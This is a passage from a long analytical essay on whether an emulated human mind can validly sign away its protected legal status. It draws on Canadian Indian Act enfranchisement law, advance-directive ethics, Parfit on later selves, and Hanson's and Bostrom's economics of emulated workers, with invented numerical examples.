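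The cut-off prolonged the effects of enfranchisement. Suppose one of two brothers with status enfranchised in 1955, while single. Both then married women without status, each had a son in 1960, and each son had a child in 1990 with a woman who was not entitled to registration. The son of the brother who kept his status was registered from birth, so the 1985 law put him under 6(1) and his child qualifies under 6(2). The enfranchised brother's son was born outside the register. When his father regained status in 1985, the son came under 6(2) because he had only one entitled parent. His child therefore does not qualify, even though the grandfather had regained status five years before the child was born.

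Parliament first dealt with the descendants of women who had lost status by marriage. Two court cases, *McIvor* and *Descheneaux*, led to amendments that took effect in 2011 and, in stages, between 2017 and 2019. Families with a history of enfranchisement had to bring their own case. Nicholas and fifteen other plaintiffs sued in 2021, and the government conceded that the rules breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for them in August 2025. According to Indigenous Services Canada's *Addressing inequities in registration due to individual enfranchisement (Nicholas decision)*, the ruling has applied since 13 June 2026, but only to people with a sufficient connection to the province. The department has put other affected applications on hold. Nicholas's lawyer says a related class action may cover 5,000 to 10,000 people.

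Courts outside British Columbia can still hold a person to an ancestor's decision. Burns (2026) reports in *Woman not entitled to Indian Act status because ancestor withdrew from treaty* that Ontario's highest court refused a woman Indian Act status in February 2026 because an ancestor had withdrawn from a treaty in the nineteenth century.

Bill S-2 would extend the repair to the whole country. Its predecessor, introduced in December 2022, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The original S-2 was meant to restore status to about 3,500 people, according to Castanet's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act, Liberals say not yet*. The Senate added a single-parent rule, letting status pass down indefinitely as long as one parent was registered, and passed the bill on 4 December 2025. Billy Morin, a Conservative MP, estimated that the wider bill would add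 about 22,000 people in its first year and 7,000 to 8,000 a year for decades.

Global News' *Manitoba chiefs urge Ottawa to pass bill expanding Indian Act status eligibility* reports that the Liberal government says it is consulting First Nations on "how, not whether" to deal with the cut-off. The bill has been before a House of Commons committee since 27 February 2026. On 22 October, Liberal members voted to delay its clause-by-clause review, according to *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026), a news release from the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, which campaigns for the amended bill. The bill was still in committee on 2 November, according to the Anishinabek Nation (2026), a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario.

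Bill S-2 would also create a milder way to leave. At present, the registrar cannot remove people who are entitled to registration, even if they ask. Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2* (2025) gives reasons people might want to be removed, such as wanting to join an American tribe that excludes people on the Canadian register, or objecting as adults to their parents' decision to register them. Under the bill, they could leave the register and give up its benefits but keep the right to register again and to pass their entitlement to their descendants. They would be waiving their status without relinquishing it, and the waiver would not affect anyone else's status.

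### A copy that already exists

None of these rules was written for copied minds, so applying them to Ines is an inference. Suppose Ines was copied last spring, and the copy, who now calls herself Nora, is a hospital bookkeeper. If Ines accepts Offer A and renounces her protected status, Nora's case for keeping hers is at least as good as Elg's. Elg's parents had authority over her because she was a child, but Nora has been a capable adult since her emulation began, and nobody has had authority to decide for her.

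Nora could still lose her status if the law made it depend on Ines's, as Canadian law once made a wife's depend on her husband's. A legislature might have a respectable reason to link the two statuses. It could stop mass copying from swamping elections by giving everyone copied from the same person a single register entry and a single vote. The Canadian experience suggests limiting any such link to the vote and giving each copy her own rights against being owned, deleted or altered. If a legislature linked those rights as well, a rule like Article 6 would let Nora keep her status until she had another protected one.

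The case is harder if the firm stores a copy before Ines signs and runs it only afterwards. Roman jurists faced a similar problem when a free woman conceived a child and became a slave before giving birth. Justinian's *Institutes* say that the child is born free, because the mother's misfortune ought not to harm a child in the womb. By that rule, the stored copy would have the status Ines had when the firm made it.

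In Case A2, Ines keeps her own status and signs a renunciation for a copy that has not yet run. This renunciation fails for a simpler reason if the law follows the American rule that nobody can renounce for someone else. Signing before the copy is made would not help, just as a citizen who meets the legal conditions for passing on her citizenship cannot arrange for her future child to be born without it.

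### A copy made afterwards

The citizenship rules would help the firm if Ines renounced her own status and the firm copied her the next day. A former citizen has no citizenship to pass on, and by the same reasoning Ines would have no status to give the copy. With her one signature, the firm could make a thousand copies without status in an afternoon, whereas the effects of enfranchisement took generations to spread through a family.

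The rule for later-born children is tolerable because they usually have another nationality and have the basic rights of a person even without one. The copy would have neither another nationality nor those rights. She has no second parent from whom to inherit a nationality, and no state would have to accept her just because she first ran on its territory. If the law treated a designed mind as property, her position would resemble that of a child born in Virginia after her mother's petition to be enslaved.

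A legislature could follow Article 1 of the Convention and grant protected status to any copy that would otherwise have none. But Ines's copies would then have rights that she lacked, despite having the same memories and abilities. She could even escape her renunciation by having herself copied and then letting her original instance stop. The firm would call this a loophole, but it could also be a reason to doubt that the renunciation should have been permanent, since the law would be denying Ines what it gave to someone exactly like her.

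The firm would argue that the copy should not count as a newborn at all, because she remembers signing.

### When the copy remembers agreeing

The comparison with birth is weakest here. Elg had no part in her parents' decision, but a copy made after Offer A remembers reading the terms, weighing them and wanting the money, and she still has the same reasons for signing. If she protests that nobody asked her, the firm can reply that she remembers agreeing. This assumes that the copy is exact, because consent given before a change of mind raises further problems.

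Some philosophers would say that the copy did sign. David Lewis held in "Survival and Identity" (1976) that if someone is going to split into two people, two people have shared one mind and body all along. On that view, both the later Ines and the copy were present at the signing. But while they shared a mind they could not want different things, so neither could have refused on her own behalf or asked for better terms. If only one of them was going to bear the loss, their joint signature is poor evidence that she accepted it.

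The firm's position is inconsistent in case A2, where Ines keeps her status and only the copy loses it. The firm has to treat the copy as the same person as Ines to hold her to the signature, but as someone else to deny her Ines's status. The copy could reply that if she counts as Ines under the contract, she also counts as Ines in the register.

The firm could answer that, even if the copy is the same person as Ines, Ines might have agreed in plain terms to have no status if she woke as the copy. The agreement would then be a wager on which of the two she would turn out to be, and people may make risky wagers. Tacitus wrote that some Germans, having lost everything at dice, would stake their freedom on a final throw, and that the loser went willingly into slavery. But a court that refuses to enforce a sale of liberty has the same reasons to refuse to enforce a bet of it. The terms are also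 worse than those of ordinary dice, because Ines can weigh the money against the risk before the copying, but afterwards the original has the money and the copy has no status. The firm could pay the copy instead, but she would have trouble keeping the money if the law treated her as property.

The American rule for minors suggests a way to test the copy's consent. A copy who remembers agreeing could have perhaps six months after she first runs to confirm the agreement or claim her status. If the consent is still hers, she will confirm it, and the firm will lose little by asking. The rule would not fit her perfectly, because Congress gives minors a second chance on the ground that they were immature when they renounced, and Ines was not. The copy's reason would be that she only now has a position of her own, with interests that differ from those of Ines, who was paid.

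The firm might complain that it paid for a copy without status and could end up with one who had rights. It could set the price to reflect that risk, or ask Ines to repay part of the fee. Similarly, under *Clyatt*, a worker who leaves may owe damages but does not have to stay. The period would be of little use if the firm could pause the copy until it ended or edit her to be content, so she might need someone independent to make sure she got her choice.

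### A new mind built from her

A firm might build a different mind by combining Ines's skill at reading tax law with designed modules for memory, speech and motivation. The result might have none of her memories and no sense of having been her. The comparison with a child works better here. The new mind did not sign anything and cannot remember signing, so Ines can consent only to the use of her own parts, as an egg donor does. She could refuse or set conditions on their use, but her agreement would not decide what the new mind is owed.

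Whether the new mind had protected status would depend on how the law defined descent. Under a cut-off like Canada's of 1985, status would run out after two generations of mixing with designed parts. A firm could deliberately build one mind that was half Ines, build a second from half of the first, and own the second outright, although nobody had renounced anything. Some chiefs fear that the Canadian cut-off will similarly leave whole communities with no federally recognised members in the next generation.

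The single-parent rule would prevent this, because any mind with some part of Ines in it would qualify. It would also cover a designed mind that contained one small piece of her, which is the weakness of any definition based on lineage alone. In 1985, First Nations leaders in Canada similarly feared that many people with no ties to their communities would become entitled to registration and strain their resources. Indian status gives access to services that cost money, but a right not to be owned or deleted does not run out as more people hold it. A legislature could apply a strict rule of descent to pensions or votes and a generous one to those basic rights.

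Case C2, in which the firm removes a copy's ability to plan before she first runs, falls between copying a person and creating a new mind. If the stored copy already has Ines's status, as the Roman rule for a child in the womb suggests, the edit destroys abilities that belong to a protected person, and Ines has no more right to allow it than a parent has to let a doctor damage a healthy infant for a fee. If the copy has no status until she runs, the firm can say that it only chose which mind to start, and it could avoid the rules on copying by making every edit while the copy was in storage. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would have to protect a copy from the moment the firm made it.

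## Can consent given before a mental change bind the person who exists after it?

An exact copy of Ines who remembers signing a renunciation still has Ines's reasons for signing it. After a deep edit, a mind may remember the signing just as clearly but no longer care about any of those reasons. If that mind objects, the firm will point to the signature, and a court will have to decide whether a person can bind someone with different values.

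Most consent does not raise this problem because the person who agrees and the person who lives with the result want much the same things. A surgical patient cannot object while under anaesthetic, but she wakes up with the same values, so she can recognise and complain about anything the surgeon did without her agreement.

### Information, freedom and capacity

Doctors and judges generally accept someone's consent if she understood what she was agreeing to, agreed freely and had the mental capacity to decide. These conditions concern the moment of agreement, and by assumption Ines meets them when she signs any of the firm's offers. A deep edit can still undermine each condition, though the claims about her that follow are again inferences.

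Capacity matters after signing as well as before. Someone who agrees to a years-long arrangement can usually withdraw later, but Offer C removes that ability. An edit that made Ines strongly want to do the firm's accounts would cause a different problem. She would pass the usual tests of capacity because she could still understand information, reason about it and state a choice. But those tests don't assess where a patient's values came from, and this one would have come from the firm.

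Freedom is also harder to secure for a mind that someone can copy. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent does not reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. They point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. A firm could refine a sales pitch this way by running a copy of Ines, making its offer, noting where she began to doubt, then resetting her and trying new wording until she said yes. The firm would not need to threaten or lie to the Ines who heard the final version. Sellers can learn from other customers when they deal with ordinary humans, but they can't rehearse on a copy of the customer.

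### Can she know what she is agreeing to?

L. A. Paul (2014) argues in *Transformative Experience* that people cannot make an informed choice about some experiences, however much they read beforehand. She asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. They would gain immortality, speed and strength, but nobody who has never been a vampire knows what it is like to be one. Such an experience transforms a person *epistemically*, because she can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally*, because it changes her core preferences and aims. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

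Several philosophers reply that people know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their arguments. Elizabeth Harman thinks that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can start from an evening's babysitting and gradually work up to imagining having a child. Nomy Arpaly thinks most of the difficulty comes from how little we use our imaginations. Her example is that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach, which few people have thought of although nothing prevented them. Paul answers Harman that anyone who already knew that much about parenthood had gone through the transformation earlier.

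These replies work well for Offer B, which makes Ines quicker at skills she already has. They are weakest for extreme changes, such as gaining or losing a sense, and Offer C seems more like losing a sense than learning a trade.

Ines could also ask people who have had the same edit, but Sarah Moss explains why their answers might not tell her much. Suppose that half of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't claim to know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, reports from edited accountants would help Ines only if she could rule out being unusual in some way that affects the result. That would be difficult because every emulated person comes from a different brain, at least while few people had tried the edit.

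Even with complete information, Ines would not know which preferences should guide her choice. She might now dread a life devoted to the firm's accounts, while the mind she would become might dread losing that life. Therapists who use psychedelic drugs already face a milder version of this problem. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* applies Paul's argument to psychedelic experiences and argues that a person whose core preferences may change no longer knows which ones to decide by.

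Courts do not void consent because someone could not know how a choice would turn out, and they could hardly do so when people have children and change religion every day without knowing. A person can accept a risk she can't picture. But because Ines can't picture the outcome of a transforming edit, her consent is more like a bet than an endorsement, and the edited mind has to live with the result. Medical ethicists have long disputed a similar arrangement.

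### Instructions from an earlier self

An advance directive is a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat her if she loses the ability to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal view, which gives a directive priority. Without one, whoever decides for the patient tries to reconstruct what she would have chosen, and considers her general interests only if that is impossible. This approach suits a patient in a permanent vegetative state, who has no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones, but people with dementia often do.

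The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993). *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts that the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman he knew with advanced dementia, as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing anything beyond palliative care if she developed dementia. If she now catches a treatable infection, her doctors have to choose between following the directive and treating a contented woman.

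Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in seeing what one values come about. An experiential interest lasts only as long as the person can enjoy the experience, so nobody has a reason to give a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin likewise held that Margo's interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia is still hers, although she no longer understands it. He gave her present wishes less authority because she had lost the capacity for autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self.

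Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a decision can affect only the present and the future. On this view, it is unfortunate if a patient's past interests went unfulfilled, but doctors can't remedy that now. Dresser also doubted that the patient is always the same person who wrote the advance directive. If a person's survival depends on psychological continuity, a drastic enough change ends one individual and begins another, so the directive's author is giving orders about someone else. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on identity. On its account, once a patient has lost the values on which she based her directive, honouring it no longer serves her autonomy, and considerations such as her well-being take precedence.

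Other critics accept that the earlier self has authority once a person's capacity falls below some threshold, but think Dworkin sets that threshold too high. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that a patient who still values her family keeps authority over her own treatment, even if she is too confused to act on what she values. Seana Shiffrin would protect anyone who can still make choices and exercise a will.

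Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's answer to the doubt about identity depends on whether the being that exists after the change is a person. If it is, letting an earlier individual run its affairs would violate its rights. If it is not, they thought, the earlier self has "something like a property right" over it, much as people have a say over their own corpses. Jaworska notes that claiming such a right over a conscious being is controversial and needs further defence.

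The mind that exists after Offer B can plan, argue and hire a lawyer. If the edit has made her someone new, then on Buchanan and Brock's view Ines's consent would not govern her. If she is still Ines, she is a competent adult, and doctors defer to what a competent patient decides now, whatever she wrote earlier. The comparison with advance directives therefore doesn't help the firm in either case, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether she is still Ines. If she asked for her protected status back, the firm would have to rely on the legal definition of an emulated person, because the earlier consent would not bind her.

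The firm has a stronger case under Offer C. The edited mind falls below Dworkin's threshold, and if it is not a person, Ines may have something like property in it, which she could transfer to the firm. But Margo's case is different, because she did not choose dementia and nobody gave it to her to gain control of her. Under Offer C, the firm would cause the incapacity that gives the earlier signature its authority, and a rule that allowed this would reward the firm for the damage.

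The two documents also have different purposes. A directive tells doctors how to treat a patient for her own sake, whereas the firm would run the edited mind for profit. The firm could appeal to Ines's critical interests only if the bargain served something she cared about, such as paying for a friend's medical care. That would be a serious argument, and Dworkin's view gives it some weight. Jaworska's view limits it, because she holds that the most vital interests of a present nonperson can outweigh even some serious interests of the earlier person. If the edited mind could suffer, its interest in not suffering might override the contract.

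### Promises and later selves

The firm might answer that Ines gave permission and also made a promise and took the money. A promise is supposed to hold even when the person who made it wants something else.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that promises hold equally well through every change. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Where they have become much weaker, he thought it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, and plausible to say that the later self's commitments are weaker too. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) had already asked whether a later self should "start with a clean slate", and suggested that his account of identity supported answering yes. He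 did not claim to have proved this in either work.

He also noticed an asymmetry between making a promise and receiving one. If a friend promises to help me and all my later selves, no change in my character can release the friend. But if I promise that I and all my later selves will help, someone can object that I can't bind my later selves any more than I can bind my neighbour. This asymmetry favours Ines. The firm could bind itself to treat her and all her successors decently, and they could all hold it to that. If Ines signed the contract for all her successors, her signature would do much less to bind them.

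Parfit's main example seems at first to help the firm. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit great estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does change his mind, and says he releases her from the promise. Parfit thinks she might reasonably believe that he can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man.

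Ines could similarly tell the firm to ignore any later protest as coming from a corrupted self. But the firm would profit from ignoring her, whereas the wife gains nothing by holding out. The middle-aged Russian also loses only the land, and remains free to leave his wife, denounce socialism and earn his own living. And he was guarding against a loss of his ideals, while the firm would be selling Ines the edit that changed hers. Ines could follow his example more closely by asking a friend, before she accepts an edit that would make her love the firm's work, to oppose any renunciation she tries to sign afterwards.

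Parfit contrasts the Russian with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. Addiction clouds judgement, which justifies the friend's later refusal without any appeal to successive selves. Most people think that a person whose judgement is not clouded can always release others from promises they made to him. The firm could therefore ignore Ines's protests after Offer B only by claiming that her judgement was clouded, which would be awkward because it would imply that the firm's own modules impair judgement.

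People can't escape an obligation just by attributing it to a past self. Parfit considers a man who says that it was only his past self who robbed the bank this morning, and replies that others could more plausibly say, "It was you". Ines couldn't spend the fee, keep the modules and then blame a former self for the contract. If obligations weaken by degrees as a person changes, a small edit leaves a debt almost intact, while one that replaced most of her character might reduce it a good deal. Readers who think that personal identity is all or nothing will say that she owes the whole debt whatever the engineers changed. Even so, the rule in *Clyatt* would limit the firm to damages.

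Parfit's account also affects what Ines may do to the mind that comes after her. He describes a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may kill him painfully in fifty years. The boy regards the old man he will become much as he regards a stranger. Parfit concludes that such great imprudence is morally wrong, because we shouldn't do to our later selves what it would be wrong to do to strangers. Like future generations, he says, future selves have no vote and can't defend themselves. He thinks this strengthens the case for preventing people from doing themselves great harm for no good reason, although it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and hard for outsiders to know what counts as a mistake.

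On this view, if the later mind is like another person, Ines agreed to a harm that will fall on someone else, and her agreement no longer excuses the firm for inflicting it. But Parfit's argument does not imply that every deep change is wrong. He imagines a hypnotist who removes his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. Although he would be much less closely connected to the person who woke up, he thinks the improvement would more than make up for this. Offer B may be like that for Ines. If she accepts Offer C to pay for her friend's treatment, she has a reason, so Parfit's words about harm "for no good reason" would not settle her case.

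### When Ines says she is glad

A year after Offer B, a journalist asks Ines whether she regrets it. She says that she is glad.

Bostrom and Shulman explain how such an answer can mislead. People may fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change to their motives, and the new motives may then make them unwilling to reverse it. This can happen without anyone lying, because people judge any proposed change by the goals they have at the time. If an edit had given Ines an overriding wish to serve the firm, she would refuse to undo it because she would see that this would leave the firm worse served.

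People also protect their ordinary values. A father would refuse a pill that made him stop loving his children, and we don't treat his refusal as a sign that something is wrong with him. Bostrom and Shulman count some of this stability as a benefit of mental editing, since it could help people break addictions and keep promises. With such an edit, Parfit's Russian could have kept his ideals without involving his wife. So Ines's refusal to reverse an edit would not show that the edit was bad for her, because a court could expect her to approve of it whether it was good or bad.

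In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a court initially thinks an edit was equally likely to have been good or bad for the person who had it. If the edit changed her deepest desires, perhaps 95 per cent of people would say they were glad after a good edit and 93 per cent after a bad one. Hearing that she is glad should then raise the court's confidence that the edit was good from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. If the edit only added skills, perhaps 90 per cent would say they were glad after a good edit and 30 per cent after a bad one, so the same statement should raise the court's confidence to 75 per cent.

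Offer B adds skills, so Ines's word deserves considerable weight, as long as the engineers altered nothing else. She might not be able to tell if they had altered something else, because a new motive would feel like something she wanted.

Her testimony is also weaker evidence about what her life would have been like without the change. Lawyers sometimes ask whether a choice makes people better off by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. In Paul's story, the chooser's friends have all become vampires and report that it is amazing, but someone who had turned the offer down might be equally pleased.

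| What the firm might claim | How far her answer supports it |
|---|---|
| The modules suit her | Fairly well, if the edit left her motives alone |
| She is better off than she would have been | Weakly, because she might have been glad either way |
| Her consent was valid when she gave it | Not at all, because that depends on what she knew and what pressure she faced at the time |
| She accepts the loss of her status | Only if the journalist asked about her status as well as the modules |
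| She will go on accepting it | Weakly, because she can change her mind |
| Her old signature binds her | Not at all, because she is not trying to get out of it |

Her answer could matter more if treated as a new decision. Ines now knows what life with the modules is like, which she could not fully know when she signed, so her agreement today is better informed. If a court wanted to know whether she accepted her position, it should ask her again instead of reading the contract. But she would also have to answer freely, and she has no protected status, so the firm can pause or delete her while she talks to a journalist. Bostrom and Shulman suggest another check, in which an earlier saved state of a mind approves or vetoes later changes.

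### AI agents as constitutional drafters

Anyone drafting a constitution for minds that can rewrite themselves might be expected to ask whether consent given before a change still holds afterwards. In *Can AI agents make law?*, a study from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had AI agents draft forty such constitutions in April 2026. They used six families of language model, and in each session one model played every part. The parts were a neutral secretary, five debaters with fixed outlooks, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, and, in half the sessions, an authoritarian opponent. The brief asked for the rights, obligations and red lines of an AI nation in a virtual world, which humans could also enter in half the sessions. The debaters drafted articles separately, commented on one another's anonymised proposals and made final arguments. The secretary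 then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on each point.

Of the 627 clauses in the forty constitutions, 35 set rules on consent to modification, including rules against rolling an agent back to an earlier state, merging it with another or rewriting its values without its agreement. Another 49 covered agents that change themselves. Of these, 41 made self-modification a right, none banned it, and only one limited it for the agent's own sake. No session distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own goals.

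No clause addressed whether consent given before a rollback, a split or a rewrite binds the mind that exists afterwards. The closest one gave agents the ability to reverse any change while "preserving a verifiable chain of cognitive continuity", which assumes the continuity in question. Ricaud and Galushko attribute the omission to a limit in the models' reasoning. Human rules on consent assume that the person who consents survives what she consents to. The models applied those rules to minds for which this may be false, but did not formulate the new premise such minds would require.

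The result does not establish what the law should be, and the imagined citizens were designed minds, not emulated persons. It is also limited evidence about legal doctrine. The question was not in the brief, and the secretary had to compress each debate into two to four articles. Some of the models, such as Mistral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small and built for speed and low cost. AI tools helped sort the clauses by topic, although the researchers checked the groups themselves.

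Only 18 of the 86 termination clauses specified who could end an agent, although human law has detailed rules about who may deprive a person of life or liberty, and by what procedure. So the models also left out matters that human law covers thoroughly, and the fact that they didn't address consent can't prove that the law doesn't.

The law on advance directives is better evidence that the ordinary rules of consent don't settle whether an earlier self can bind a later one. When a patient can no longer decide, the usual ranking of standards puts her directive first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this ranking overlooks possible conflicts between the interests of the earlier and present selves. Dresser, Buchanan and Brock asked what gives the earlier self authority if she no longer exists. A legislature that copied the ordinary rules of consent into a statute on emulated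 persons would have to address that question separately.

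## What if giving up status becomes the price of work?

Ines can turn the firm down today and carry on as she was. But once enough other accountants have taken the modules or signed away their status, clients will expect their speed and prices, and an accountant who refuses may get no work. A rule that stopped everyone from giving up status would protect her from her competitors' decisions as well as her own. Bostrom and Shulman name employers among the groups that might press people to change their motives once technology makes that easy. They don't work out how the pressure would build, but simple arithmetic can show it.

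### Ten workers and one pool of pay

In an example with invented figures, ten emulated accountants share 100 units of pay in proportion to what each produces. Each produces 10 units of work and so earns 10 units of pay. An edit would raise a worker's output to 15, but she would lose her protected status, which each accountant values at 3 units of pay.

The first worker to edit produces 15 of the group's 105 units and earns about 14.3. Subtracting 3 for her lost status leaves 11.3, so the edit is worth it to her. The other nine, who haven't edited, drop to about 9.5 each. The edit is also worth it to the second worker and to everyone after her. When nine have edited, the last holdout earns about 6.9. If she edits too, she will earn 10 and lose a status worth 3, leaving her with 7. So she edits, and all ten end up with 7 instead of the 10 they would have had if no one had edited.

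Nobody threatened or misled any of the ten workers, and each made the best choice open to her. Each would also vote for a law banning the edit, as long as it bound the other nine. A worker who vows on her own not to edit becomes the holdout.

The result depends on the figures. If the status is worth 5, the first worker to edit would finish with about 9.3, so nobody edits and a ban is unnecessary. If it is worth 4, two workers edit and the other eight would lose by joining them. All ten still end up slightly worse off than before, including the two who edited.

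The assumption that the pool of pay is fixed matters more. If clients paid for the extra work, so that the pool grew to 150 once everyone had edited, each worker would earn 15, or 12 after subtracting the 3 that the lost status was worth. A ban would leave each of them 2 worse off. The workers break even if the pool grows to 130.

| Value of the status | Total pay | Without a ban | Effect of a ban on the workers |
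|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays at 100 | All edit and end with 7 | Each gains 3 |
| 4 | Stays at 100 | Two edit and end with about 9.6; the other eight have about 9.1 | The two gain about 0.4 each, the others about 0.9 |
| 5 | Stays at 100 | Nobody edits; all keep 10 | None |
| 3 | Grows to 150 | All edit and end with 12 | Each loses 2 |

These figures leave out the clients. If the pool stays at 100 and everyone edits, clients get 150 units of work for the price of 100. If the extra work is worth more to them than the 30 units of status the workers lose, they could fully compensate the workers and still be better off. So the example shows that a ban can be good for workers, but not that it is good for everyone. The case for a ban is stronger if workers compete by signing renunciations like Offer A. Signing doesn't make anyone work faster, and much of what the firm gains from a worker who can't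 refuse to be copied or paused comes at her expense.

### Would it pay to own emulated workers?

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) gives reasons to expect that extra output would not raise pay for long. He describes a competitive, lightly regulated economy of emulated persons, or "ems". Once firms have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware. Anyone who needs another good accountant can copy one. He expects most ems to work most of the time, but not to be miserable, since they need not feel hunger, pain or sickness. He also lists sales of votes and citizenship among the new institutions such an economy might adopt.

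Copying makes the race among the ten accountants harsher. Suppose the firm makes nine copies of the first worker who edits herself, and that running any mind costs 5 units. Ten edited workers and nine unedited ones now share the 100. An unedited worker earns about 4.2, which doesn't cover the computer she runs on. If she edits, she earns about 6.1 and can pay for it. She would be giving up a status worth 3 for a rise of about 2, a trade she would have refused when she could still cover her running costs without editing. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to part of a book by Bostrom, predicted that people would accept extensive changes to their minds with hardly any assurances if the alternative was starvation.

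Hanson nevertheless doubts that slavery would be common, because an owner must pay for the worker's hardware and low wages would leave little profit. But at the top of Hanson's wage range, four times the cost of the hardware, the owner would keep three quarters of the wage.

Hanson makes his fuller argument in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights. Owners who held all three and used them fully did best where the work was simple and easy to watch, as on plantations. Where a job needed judgement or goodwill, owners often let slaves manage their own work and keep some of the income, and some slaves bought their freedom. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so an employer could get nearly everything he wanted from a worker who only owed him money.

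He admits that ems would be easier to watch and to stop from escaping. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery and even one productive em became a slave, her copies could fill every job for which slavery was efficient. A shortage of people willing to become slaves would therefore not limit slavery.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. He expects most humans, and therefore the law, not to regard ems as human. Owners would choose to scan the brains of docile people. He thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an employer can't tell how much they are capable of, and that copying removes that obstacle. An owner could run a few dozen copies, make their lives depend on their results, and then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did worse.

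Hanson replies that employers don't prize docility today. Psychologists group it with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. He found no data on whether docile slaves sold for more, although buyers in the American South paid more for slaves whose sellers guaranteed they would not run away. That guarantee is close to what Caplan means by docility. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, raised a better objection. An em running about a thousand times faster than a human would do three or four years of work between an owner's daily inspections, so a human could hardly supervise it closely. The owner could have other ems supervise it, but would then have to trust those ems.

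Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious and says they would suffer no more than paper in a shredder, so his prediction doesn't trouble him. It should trouble anyone who thinks an emulation continues the life of the person scanned. His argument also begins with ems who have no legal protection. Ines has legal protection, but by agreeing to Offer A she would give it up and be in the position his ems start in.

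### One volunteer, a million copies

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that it may hardly matter whether emulated workers are slaves or free. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on staying alive, and an owner would spend the same amount on a slave. If a law gave workers more than that, investors would copy people who were happy to work for the minimum, and perhaps even people who wanted to hand the surplus back. Investors could do some of this without editing anyone, by choosing carefully among the kinds of people who already exist. In those cases, Bales's objection to designing willing servants would have less force, because nobody would have designed the workers' desires.

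Bostrom's argument holds for income but not for the other rights that Hanson distinguishes. A free worker on a subsistence wage can still refuse to be copied or leave for another employer, and the law punishes an employer who hurts her. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* similarly said that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves.

Bostrom also imagines a worker who wakes up each morning rested and loyal. He remembers years of training, a holiday and a rousing speech, and is eager to start. At the end of the day the firm erases him, and the next morning restarts the same saved state. He isn't much troubled by this, because the firm would not have chosen to copy someone who was.

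Bostrom and Shulman also worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" to meet demand, even if every copy consented. An official who checks one consent at a time could easily miss this danger. Suppose that only one of 10,000 emulated persons would gladly sign a renunciation of her status, and she lets a firm make a million copies of her. Even if the firm asks each copy and respects the answer, about 99 per cent of emulated persons will then have gladly signed. The other 9,999 still object, but they have to compete with her copies for work.

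Mill would accept her choice as evidence that she finds the life endurable, and he may be right. If she and her copies are content, it is hard to say that the firm has wronged them, at least until one of them changes her mind and finds that she has no rights. The people who have to match her terms have a stronger complaint. Individual hearings at Tule Lake missed the pressure that the camp put on everyone who applied. Here they would fail for a different reason, because they would examine only the volunteer, who would be under no pressure, and not the people who would be.

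Competition could also lead people to accept something like Offer B one small step at a time. Bostrom describes emulations that hire specialist modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Anyone who kept doing these things herself would be like someone who grows her own vegetables as a hobby, and she would eventually lose out if the more efficient kept gaining at the expense of the less efficient. If the law based status on how much of a mind came from the original scan, most people might lose their status this way without ever deciding to give it up.

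### Economic reasons for forbidding a sale

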